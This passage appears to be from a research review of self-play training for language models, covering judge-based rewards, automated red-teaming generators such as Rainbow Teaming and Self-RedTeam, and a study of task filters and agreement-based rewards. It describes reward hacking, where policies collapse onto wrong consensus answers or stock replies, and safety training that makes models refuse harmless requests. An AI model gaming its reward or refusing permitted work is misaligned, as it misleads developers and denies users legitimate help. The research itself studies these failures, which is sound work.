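| Version, four-billion-parameter policy | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
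|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge, 8 billion parameters | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Retrained judge, 8 billion parameters | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| Frozen judge, 3 billion parameters | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| Retrained judge, 3 billion parameters | 52.6 | 22.3 |

Retraining the judge helped at both judge sizes, mainly on open-ended tasks, but most of the gain occurred even with a frozen judge. The smaller frozen judge led to an open-ended score 3.2 points higher than the larger one did, although it is much less accurate on standard tests of reward models. If that difference is due to chance, the 4.4-point benefit of retraining the larger judge is uncertain too.

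All the ablations in *J-Zero* concern the judge. The paper has no run with an untrained generator or a fixed set of prompts, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from aiming prompts at the policy.

### Whether the assumed order of the pairs holds

Chu and colleagues checked their labels by having Claude Opus 4.8 choose the better answer in each pair. They presented the answers in both orders and dropped ties. Claude chose the policy's answer over the generator's 88% of the time in the first iteration. This fell to about 66% later, perhaps because the tasks became so hard that both gave poor answers.

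The assumption that combined answers are better was usually wrong at first. Claude preferred the combined answer only 21% of the time in the first iteration. The share first passed half in the fourth iteration and later reached roughly 70% to 80%. Averaged over both kinds of pair, about 55% of the first iteration's labels were right by this measure, little better than chance. The errors also don't cancel out as random ones would, because they consistently train the judge to prefer the combined answer.

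The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, still rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run. Most of the improvement was on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style, so the judge wasn't simply learning to prefer polished text. Training used only about 500 pairs per iteration, which may have limited the damage from bad labels. Removing the combined answers lowered the overall score by 1.6 points, so they seem to have helped on balance. Introducing them only from the fourth iteration might have worked even better.

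### The human data inside a "zero data" system

J-Zero uses no external prompts or labels during training, but its starting judge had already been trained on a large amount of human preference data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained that judge on 26 million preference pairs selected from more than 40 public sources. People carefully checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled much more, guided by human-labelled examples. In an early test of the method, curation by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3.

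J-Zero reuses old human judgements on new prompts, and it is an open question how far those judgements extend. The generator's instructions also add some human guidance by listing the kinds of request to write, giving two examples, and limiting mathematics and logic problems to about one in six requests.

Skywork-Reward-V2, the judge, was itself trained partly on data that targeted its weaknesses. In each round of curation, the researchers found human-labelled pairs that the current reward model judged wrongly or with low confidence, then retrieved similar pairs from the public data for labelling. They did not write any new prompts.

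### Language Self-Play and G-Zero

An earlier paper, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), used one model both to write prompts and to answer them, and rewarded prompts whose answers got low scores from a reward model. With an older reward model, the model being trained often learned to answer most requests in Python code, whatever the question. The researchers so had the starting model also score the quality of each exchange. They also switched to a three-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which they found much more reliable.

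Kuba and colleagues measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. Because of ties, an unchanged model would win about a third of the time. Language Self-Play won 40.6% of comparisons, and ordinary GRPO on an existing set of prompts won 40.9%. Self-play after GRPO raised the win rate to 43.1%, but the same training without the quality score lowered it to 40.0%. Self-play made the model worse on a set of queries typical of chatbot users, which they attribute to the orderly style of the generated prompts.

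The published examples also drift towards impossible tasks. After 1,000 iterations, the generator produced a prompt for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. The policy's response said this might be impossible, then offered a design that assumed the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times. A reward model that scores mainly on structure and confidence could easily miss such a mistake.

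Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid using a judge in training. Their generator writes a prompt and a hint, and the policy answers without the hint. The generator's reward is the average, over the tokens of that answer, of

log P(token | prompt) − log P(token | prompt and hint),

with deductions for long hints and repeated prompts. If the hint lowers the probability of every token from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward before deductions is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. DPO then trains the policy to prefer an answer written with the hint to one written without it.

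This measures how much the hint changes the answer, not how much the answer improves. The hint "reply in Welsh" would make any English answer very unlikely, so it could earn a high reward. Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the largest change, partly because those hints may give away the solution. In the first round, training on the discarded half raised the average score from 33.95 to 34.04, while training on the other half raised it to 34.96. The pairs that best met the generator's objective were less useful for training, although the differences are small. After two rounds, the average had risen from 33.95 to 35.43 with one policy and from 42.77 to 43.90 with another.

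### How reliable the labels are on generated prompts

Reward models are least reliable on the kind of prompt that generators tend to write. The Skywork model that J-Zero starts from agrees with people on 77% of the pairs in a test of human preferences. In a harder test, where it must pick the best of several responses, it is right 97% of the time on safety but only 66% of the time on following precise instructions. The smaller model that Kuba and colleagues used is right 46% of the time on precise instructions. A generator that adds constraints, such as asking for a programming language in under 1,000 characters, moves training towards the prompts that the judge grades least accurately.

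Rubrics can help only if they are sound, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing their flaws before training. It also cites recent benchmarks that test generated rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks. A rubric would fail such a test if it gave high marks to a confident submarine design.

Human labels have limits too. The strong judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders on medical and science answers about as well as human graders agree with one another, but that still leaves many disputed criteria. Liu and colleagues found that human labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools. Quick votes on difficult generated prompts may therefore add little.

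None of the four self-play experiments reports new human preference labels on its generated prompts. Language models also graded the final open-ended tests. If these graders share a bias with the training judge, such as a bias toward long answers, scores can rise without any improvement that users would notice. Chu and colleagues' check of their pairs is useful, but it compares one model's judgments with another's.

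Researchers could fill much of this gap with a modest study. They could take 300 prompts from the first iteration, 300 from the last and 300 from real users, and have five people compare two responses to each prompt, with the option to mark it unanswerable. If people still agree with one another on the late prompts but no longer agree with the judge, the late prompts expose weaknesses in the judge. If people also stop agreeing with one another, the prompts have probably become unclear or a matter of taste, and a better judge wouldn't help.

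## Experiments with generated adversarial prompts for safety training

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. For a language model, the attacks are prompts meant to produce harmful output. Developers can use these prompts to measure safety, or train the model on the prompts that succeed. Papers usually call the generator the attacker and the policy the defender. A policy can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, and many generators target only the first kind.

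### Early generators and their collapse

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a 280-billion-parameter model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model. It had a one-line instruction and no information about the chatbot's weaknesses. A classifier judged 3.7% of the replies offensive, so even untargeted generation found more than 18,000 failures.

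They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning to elicit offensive replies. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. A policy trained on these questions would mostly learn to handle one kind of question.

A KL penalty limits this collapse by keeping the generator near its starting behaviour. Let μ₀(x) be the starting probability of prompt x, r(x) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal generator then writes x with probability proportional to μ₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β). Suppose two prompts start out equally likely and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The generator writes the higher-reward one 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.01. When Perez and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the generated questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

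A prompt generator can collapse into repeating itself and still fail to elicit harmful text. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to elicit toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a small older model, and gave it an extra reward for prompts that differed from others in the same batch. On average, 31% of the resulting completions were toxic, compared with less than 1% without adversarial prompts. When they removed the extra reward, the generator repeated two words almost exclusively and elicited no toxic text.

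In their second experiment, Casper and colleagues trained a generator to elicit false statements from GPT-3. They first rewarded it using a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, and the generator learned to write toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably labelled false. They got better results after people labelled 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither.

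### Ways to keep attacks varied

If a novelty reward like the one Casper and colleagues used measures difference by topic or wording, a generator can earn it by using one tactic on many topics. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI noticed this problem and, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the work into two steps.

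First, a language model writes many goals, each with its own test of success. For example, if the goal is to make a model urge daily exercise, the test is whether the response does so. Because each goal has its own test, a generator can't get the reward for one goal by achieving an easier one. Second, the generator makes several attempts at each goal. It is given its earlier attempts, and it gets a higher reward when a new attempt succeeds and differs from them in style or tactics.

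Another option is to sample in proportion to some function of the reward instead of always pursuing the highest reward. Perez and colleagues did this without training the generator, by prompting it with five earlier questions to imitate. They chose these with probability proportional to exp(10r), where r is the classifier's estimated probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 150 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.4, but weaker questions could still be chosen. The new questions drew offensive replies more often, with little loss of variety.

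*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) stores prompts in a grid of ten harm categories and ten attack styles, with at most one prompt per cell. At each step, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a different cell. The policy answers the new prompt, and a judge compares the response with the response to the prompt already in that cell. The new prompt replaces the old one only if its response is more harmful.

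Near-copies of a very effective prompt could still fill many cells, so Rainbow Teaming discards rewrites that are too similar to the original. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but the prompts overlapped much more. The developers have to choose the categories in advance, so the archive may not cover harms they didn't list.

### What training on an archive did

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, a model that Meta had already trained for safety. They paired the 1,200 prompts from 12 archives with refusals written by a larger model, and trained the policy to imitate those refusals. This kind of training can use prompts on which the policy fails every time, which GRPO can't. These are the results:

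| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, 300 held-out archive prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| Successful attacks, new search against the current policy | 92% | 39% |
| Successful attacks, a different automated method (PAIR) | 14% | 0% |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 22.4% | 21.9% |

The first row overstates the policy's safety because the held-out prompts came from the same kind of search as the training prompts, against the same earlier policy. When the researchers repeated the search against the trained policy, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded, which is a better guide to what an adaptive attacker could do. The PAIR result is encouraging because PAIR works differently, although its success rate was already low before training.

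Samvelyan and colleagues describe the change in helpfulness as a 0.5% drop and expect that mixing in ordinary helpful examples would remove it. But they measured helpfulness on general requests for help, while every training example was a refusal. Their main experiments don't test harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, where this training would be most likely to cause unnecessary refusals.

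The experiments also didn't include a policy trained on untargeted harmful prompts for comparison. The attacks were only partly specific to their target, since on average they succeeded about half as often against a different model as against their target. They transferred less well to safer models. Prompts found against Mistral 7B, a less safe model, succeeded against Llama 2-chat only 1% of the time, compared with 95% for prompts found against Llama 2-chat itself. An archive built for a much less safe model may therefore contain almost no prompts that currently succeed against a safer one.

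Meta has used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models, according to an impact statement in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024). The statement gives no figures for the improvement.

### Training the generator and policy together

If a new search still succeeds 39% of the time, the obvious next step is to keep searching and retraining. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, alternated between training a generator to produce unsafe responses and training a policy to avoid them. This table shows how often harmful prompts from four test collections succeeded:

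| Policy training | Anthropic red team | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| Co-training without a diversity reward | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| Co-training with a diversity reward | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

Without the diversity reward, co-training lowered attack success by only 0.5 to 2.2 points more than fixed prompts did. Adding the diversity reward lowered it by another 4.4 to 7.5 points. Variety may therefore have mattered more than adapting to the policy, but Zheng and colleagues didn't run the comparison needed to confirm this, which is to train a policy on varied attacks from a generator that doesn't adapt to it. Their main results also cover only safety, so a policy that refused every request would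 have scored perfectly.

They prove that their two players approach a Nash equilibrium. After T rounds, the amount the players could still gain by switching strategies is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes each player finds its exact optimum in every round, and it applies to the average of all the policies, not the last one.

In this game, the generator minimises the model's reward instead of maximising its regret. This usually risks favouring impossible prompts, but the risk is smaller here because a refusal is a good response to almost any harmful request. However, because refusing is easy, there is a different danger, which a second equilibrium argument makes clearer.

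### What a safe equilibrium guarantees

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains one language model as both generator and policy. In their theoretical game, an unsafe response earns the policy −1, a safe response earns at least 0, and a bare refusal earns 0. The generator tries to minimise the policy's reward. They proved that at a Nash equilibrium, the policy responds safely to every prompt.

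The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The generator could send that prompt every time, which would hold the policy's reward at −1. The policy could then do better by refusing everything, so the two players couldn't have been at equilibrium.

This argument assumes the policy always gives the same response to a given prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the argument guarantees only that their average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a policy earns +0.5 for a useful safe response and −1 for an unsafe one, and 10% of its responses are unsafe. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, so switching to refusals would lower its reward even though it would eliminate the unsafe responses.

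The theorem also requires training to reach the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues don't claim to guarantee. "Safe" here means rated safe by the reward model. The theorem doesn't guarantee helpfulness either, since a policy that refuses everything also satisfies its conclusion.

Self-RedTeam includes several precautions against such a policy. Half of its seed prompts are harmful, and half are harmless requests that resemble them. The generator rewrites some of each and earns a reward when the policy helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. It also earns a bonus for preserving the seed's intent, which discourages it from turning harmless requests into harmful ones. To preserve general helpfulness, the training data also includes ordinary instructions paired with the starting model's own answers.

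They compared self-play with reinforcement learning on fixed prompts, using the same ordinary instructions in both versions. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter policy:

| Measure | Before training | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless lookalike requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
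| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

Self-play made the policy more robust than training on fixed prompts did, most clearly on WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the seeds. But the fixed-prompt policy seems to have trained only on unrewritten requests, and self-play also produced about 50% more training samples. A comparison with an untrained generator rewriting the same seeds would have better isolated the effect of targeting the policy's current weaknesses.

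The gains extended to other attack methods, though not equally. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, while an attack that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

When Liu and colleagues left out the ordinary instructions, self-play reduced successful WildJailbreak attacks further, to 27.2%, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 21.0. Training on fixed prompts without those instructions also lowered the score, to 22.5, so the generated attacks probably weren't the main cause. Both versions wrote private reasoning before answering, and a self-play version without this reasoning scored 37.7.

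### Refusing harmless requests

Attack success can fall simply because a model refuses more requests. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, a method that perturbs a model's internal activations, on Llama-3.1-8B. It nearly eliminated harmful responses, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals, down from 92.4%.

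Self-RedTeam had less extreme results, but some models answered fewer harmless requests after the training. Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 98.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests to 93.6%. A version of that model whose safety training researchers had removed went from 99.2% to 80.6%.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a Microsoft experiment called AdvGRPO that trains a separate generator and policy with GRPO. It also mixes harmless requests into the policy's training and rewards helpful answers to them. The researchers compared it with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, the method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025). AdvGame rejects the assumption that one player's gain must be the other's loss, and gives the generator and policy separate objectives. All the results are for Qwen2.5-7B:

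| Training | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B generator | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B generator | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

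AdvGame was best at resisting attacks, but its policy failed to answer almost a fifth of the harmless XSTest requests. With AdvGRPO, the larger generator made the policy safer but also more likely to refuse. The original model refused about 0.8% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, while this policy refused about 11.2%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say compliance remained high, but the increase in refusals would matter to people asking about medicines or computer security.

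Small differences between the methods' scores mean little, because Bullwinkel and colleagues took the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame scores from the AdvGame paper. For the same base model, Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam answered 96.0% of harmless XSTest requests, rather than 82.8%. Differences in training or evaluation could explain the gap.

AdvGRPO also needed a capable generator from the start. When both models started untrained, the policy quickly learned to deflect weak attacks, leaving little variation in its rewards to learn from. Over three runs each, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 21.8% of the time when the generator had trained beforehand and 32.1% when it hadn't, though results varied widely in the latter case. To get more varied rewards, *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) gives more weight to tasks on which the policy's rewards differ between attempts.

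### Generators that narrow as they improve

A collection of attacks that people had shared online still succeeded against AdvGRPO's policy 24% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the generator's attacks had become too alike. They tried two methods for keeping the generator's word choice more random, but one improved variety only slightly and the other left the main tactic unchanged. They suggest rewarding new tactics instead, as Beutel and colleagues did.

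*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports a follow-up Microsoft experiment that measured this narrowing over three co-training runs. The generator earned a reward only for successful attacks. For each of 26 harmful requests, Tava measured the average distance in meaning between the generator's attacks and compared it with the same average for the untrained generator.

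By the end, this variety had fallen by 37% to 39%, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original policy had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. One family of tactics accounted for 14% of successful attacks early in training and 63% late in training. In two of the runs, variety had first increased, by as much as 66%, so a shorter experiment might have missed the decline.

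Part of the decline in variety may be due to longer attacks, since longer texts tend to score as more alike. Among attacks of similar length, variety fell by 28% to 32%. Tava also saw that variety had fallen before deciding when to stop, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

These findings may be consistent with Self-RedTeam, even though co-training kept attacks varied there, because the two studies used different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared their generator with one trained against a fixed policy, and found that the fixed-policy generator used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Tava compared each generator with the same generator before training, and did not test one trained against a fixed policy. Co-training may therefore slow the loss of variety without stopping it. Self-RedTeam also drew on thousands of seeds, while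 each of Tava's generators trained on the same 96 requests throughout.

The policy in Tava's experiment didn't keep up with the generator. The median share of training attacks that beat the current policy rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. Refusals of harmless prompts increased by at most two out of 56, but those prompts were ordinary instructions, so they are weak evidence of how often the policy refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Tava didn't run the planned tests on held-out harmful requests, so the effect of training on the policy's robustness to new attacks is unknown.

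Both Microsoft studies used small open models and public benchmarks. They measured attack success, variety and some unnecessary refusals, but not how an assistant trained on generated attacks behaves with real users after deployment.

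## A factorial experiment on filtering generated tasks

SCOPE did worse without its quality checks, and also without its length penalty, which is part of the reward. Self-play may therefore depend on both the filter and the reward, and it isn't obvious which matters more. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the filter and the reward separately in a system modelled on Absolute Zero, where one language model writes short programs and also predicts what they do.

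### The task, the filter and the rewards

The generator writes a Python function, an input and an expected output. The policy receives only the function and the input, and must predict what the program prints. With the filter on, the system runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish with the same output. Without the filter, the system admits anything in a readable format, including programs that crash.

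The policy answers each task 16 times. Under the truth-based reward, an answer earns 1 if it matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. The agreement-based reward ignores the real output and gives each answer the share of the 16 answers that are the same as it, counting itself. An answer that appears ten times earns 10/16, or 0.625. (R-Zero's pseudo-labels rely on the same idea, but give the most common answer full marks and the others nothing.)

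The generator's reward is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, where s is the solve rate (here over eight attempts). But Absolute Zero gives no reward for a task that the policy never solves, while here such a task earns the full reward, so the filter has more bad tasks to remove. In the truth-based version, an attempt succeeds if it matches the program's real output. In the other version, it has to match the output the generator predicted, so the generator can also earn reward by predicting its own program's output incorrectly.

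Python complicates the experiment because the model was already trained on a lot of it and some programs have no fixed output. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5 when x is 3 and y is −5. Every expression that runs has exactly one output, a whole number. The filter rejects expressions that fail on any of 25 test inputs, such as DIV(x, y), which fails when y is 0.

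### Seven combinations

Two generator rewards, two policy rewards and two filter settings make eight combinations, of which Pu and colleagues ran seven. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language. These are the accuracies after training:

| Filter | Generator's reward | Policy's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Truth | Truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
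| On | Truth | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own expected output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own expected output | Truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Truth | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own expected output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, rewarding the policy for agreement instead of truth lowered the score by 0.04 when the filter was on. Turning the filter off lowered it by at least 0.66, whichever rewards were used. Filtered and unfiltered runs split the same way on tests of writing code and guessing a program's input. The experiment did not control for learning the answer format, which may account for part of the rise from 0.14, as in SQLM's algebra runs.

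The results for the artificial language are less extreme. Without the filter, only the policies trained on agreement fell well below their starting point. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is redundant for a policy trained on truth when every expression has a single output. Such policies didn't need the filter to avoid collapse, but the two trained without it, which scored 0.50 and 0.58, didn't clearly improve. Each score comes from 150 expressions, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so the filter may still help these policies learn.

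### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose the program is `print(round(2.5))`. Python rounds a half to the nearest even number, so it prints 2, but many people would expect 3. The policy's 16 answers might receive these rewards:

| Answer | Times given | Agreement reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.625 | +0.76 |
| 2 (correct) | 4 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.125 | −1.68 |

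Training makes 3 more likely and the correct answer less likely. Once all 16 answers are 3, each earns the maximum reward of 1 and the advantages fall to zero.

Pu and colleagues track this by subtracting the share of correct answers from the average agreement reward. This gap is 1 for 16 identical wrong answers. In both unfiltered Python runs with an agreement-based policy, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps.

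*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proved that rewarding a model's most common answer drives that answer's share of responses towards 100%, provided it stays the most common and each update raises its share. A fully optimised update multiplies the answer's odds by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, a share of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three updates. Real updates are smaller, but they also raise the answer's share whether or not it is correct.

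The filter prevents collapse even though it never checks the policy's answers and wouldn't reject the rounding program, which prints 2 every time. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing ambiguous tasks, on which answers agree most easily.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a more detailed account in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, based on existing mathematics problems. One training step combines the updates from many prompts. If the policy makes a different mistake on each prompt, the wrong updates point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, but the updates from mistakes with something in common add up. They compared the update from each flawed reward with the update from correct answers, using the cosine between them, which is 1 when both point the same way. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed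 the same share according to the length of the response. It was about 1 for majority voting and 0.96 for a reward that on average resembles Pu and colleagues' agreement share.

By this account, a mistake about rounding halves does little damage because few other programs involve it. A program that crashes has no output to work out, so the policy could give the same stock answer to every such program and earn full agreement each time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a small model trained on majority votes for 846 steps answered 0 to questions about dissolving sugar and a spinning wheel, although its reasoning had reached the correct result both times. Pu and colleagues don't report what their collapsed policies answered, so this explanation is a guess.

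Those science questions had proper answers, so collapse can happen even when the tasks are valid. He and colleagues also saw collapse on about 17,000 existing mathematics problems, after around 1,000 steps with the most stable settings they could find. In 600-step runs, training never collapsed on 32 problems but always did on 512. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted at most 700 steps, so their filter may only have postponed the collapse of the agreement-based policies.

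Another option is to add a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026) found in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that the bonus prevented collapse on a set of mathematics problems and kept more correct answers among the samples, but made a single answer less likely to be correct. They also proved that exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority.

### Answers that depend on chance

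Unfiltered policies trained on truth failed on Python for a different reason. For example, the program `print(list({"red", "green", "blue"}))` can print the colours in six different orders, because Python doesn't keep the items of a set in a fixed order. If all six are equally likely, even a perfect policy is right only a sixth of the time. The generator's reward for the program then stays at about 0.83 or above, although the policy has nothing to learn from it. Two runs of the program would differ five times out of six, so the filter would usually reject it.

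Without the filter, programs like this filled the training data, along with others whose output depended on side effects or on how Python displays decimals. Pu and colleagues say this made the truth-based reward uninformative. That explains why the policy stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on unreliable checkers, found that an uninformative reward leaves a policy drifting with no systematic change. Training on noise may have damaged something basic, such as the answer format, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

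### Why access to the truth sped up the failure

Without the filter, the agreement-based policy collapsed on Python in fewer steps when its generator's reward used the ground truth. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that such a generator concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the policy's answers can quickly come to agree.

The reward formula shows how this could happen. If the policy gives 16 different answers to a messy program, each earns 1/16, all the advantages are zero, and the policy doesn't change. When 12 of the 16 answers to a clean program agree, training immediately pushes the policy towards giving that answer every time. The correct answer affects only which tasks the generator writes, so it can't correct the policy when the consensus is wrong. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

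The evidence for the paradox is thin, resting mainly on the speed of two Python runs that both ended below 0.01. In the artificial language, the policy whose generator had access to the truth finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. Pu and colleagues could test their explanation by saving the tasks from both generators and training new agreement-based policies on each set.

### Letting some failed programs through

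Pu and colleagues then had the filter admit a fixed share of the programs that failed its check. In these runs, the policy was rewarded for agreement, and the generator's reward depended on its own expected outputs. When the filter admitted no failing programs, the gap between reward and accuracy in training was 0.16. Admitting 5% of them raised the gap to 0.44 but barely changed accuracy on the Python validation tasks, which went from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

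A broader validation score, which also covered easier and less closely related tasks, was less sensitive to the failure. With a 40% leak, the policy could no longer do the task it was training on, but the score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The score fell below its starting value only with a 70% leak.

The share of bad tasks in training depends on how often the generator writes bad programs, as well as on the leak rate. If 80% of new programs fail the check, a 5% leak admits 4 bad programs for every 20 good ones, so a sixth of the new training tasks are bad. If the generator gets worse, that share rises even if the leak rate stays the same.

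On fixed tasks, training seems to tolerate much more noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on existing programming problems and reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of answers. Reversing 20% of groups lowered performance by about one percentage point and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though the uncertainty was larger than those differences. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a model will learn whenever the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

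Pu and colleagues argue that self-play is more fragile because bad tasks that pass the filter influence what the generator writes next. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Plesner and colleagues' policy still learned mostly from real test results, while the policy in the leak experiment never received the ground truth. Rad and colleagues' condition also applies to grading answers rather than admitting tasks.

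The exact thresholds are uncertain too. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. A 5% leak from the start had barely reduced accuracy. It would be odd for a later leak to do more damage, so single runs may vary a lot.

A looser filter didn't solve the shortage of new tasks either. Late in training with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the generator's tasks entered the training data, and the policy stopped improving once it had exhausted the old tasks. Leaks of up to 20% didn't raise that share. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that tasks match the policy's ability.

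A rising agreement reward is poor evidence of progress. Developers could regularly check a sample of training answers for correctness and track the gap between reward and accuracy, which widened here well before validation accuracy fell. A wide gap doesn't mean collapse is imminent, as the policy with a 5% leak from the beginning kept its validation accuracy. Developers should also report accuracy on each kind of task separately. Where checking answers takes too much work, they could count how often a policy gives the same answer to unrelated prompts, which would have revealed the one that answered 0 to everything.

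### Whether a filter is enough elsewhere

The experiment used one four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and two versions of the same task. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. Every generator was rewarded for the policy's failures, so there is no untargeted control. A generator with no incentive to write unanswerable tasks might need the filter less.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied invalid tasks in R-Zero with the same base model, using mathematics questions whose validity no program can check. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged 76.5% of the generated questions valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's own filter, which keeps questions on which the policy's answers partly agree, lowered the fifth-round figure to 27.6%. An ambiguous question tends to split the answers, so it looks like a valid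 question of medium difficulty.

They then compared two training sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. Training on the set with invalid questions raised the model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 46.2 to 46.5, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9.

Their remedy is the closest substitute for a program check. They first trained the policy to recognise invalid questions, using GPT-5.6-Sol's judgements, and then rejected any new question that the policy called invalid in more than half of nine responses. This method, combined with a check for repeated questions, kept the policy above its starting point for ten rounds, while R-Zero ended well below it.

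A strict filter isn't always enough, however. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly trained code models on their own programs, filtered either by the model's own judgement or by fixed rules such as whether the code compiled, which doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Every version performed worse at the end than at the start. When the model gave its own programs a yes-or-no score, its approval rate rose while their correctness fell. These models learned by imitating accepted programs, without a reward for correct answers.

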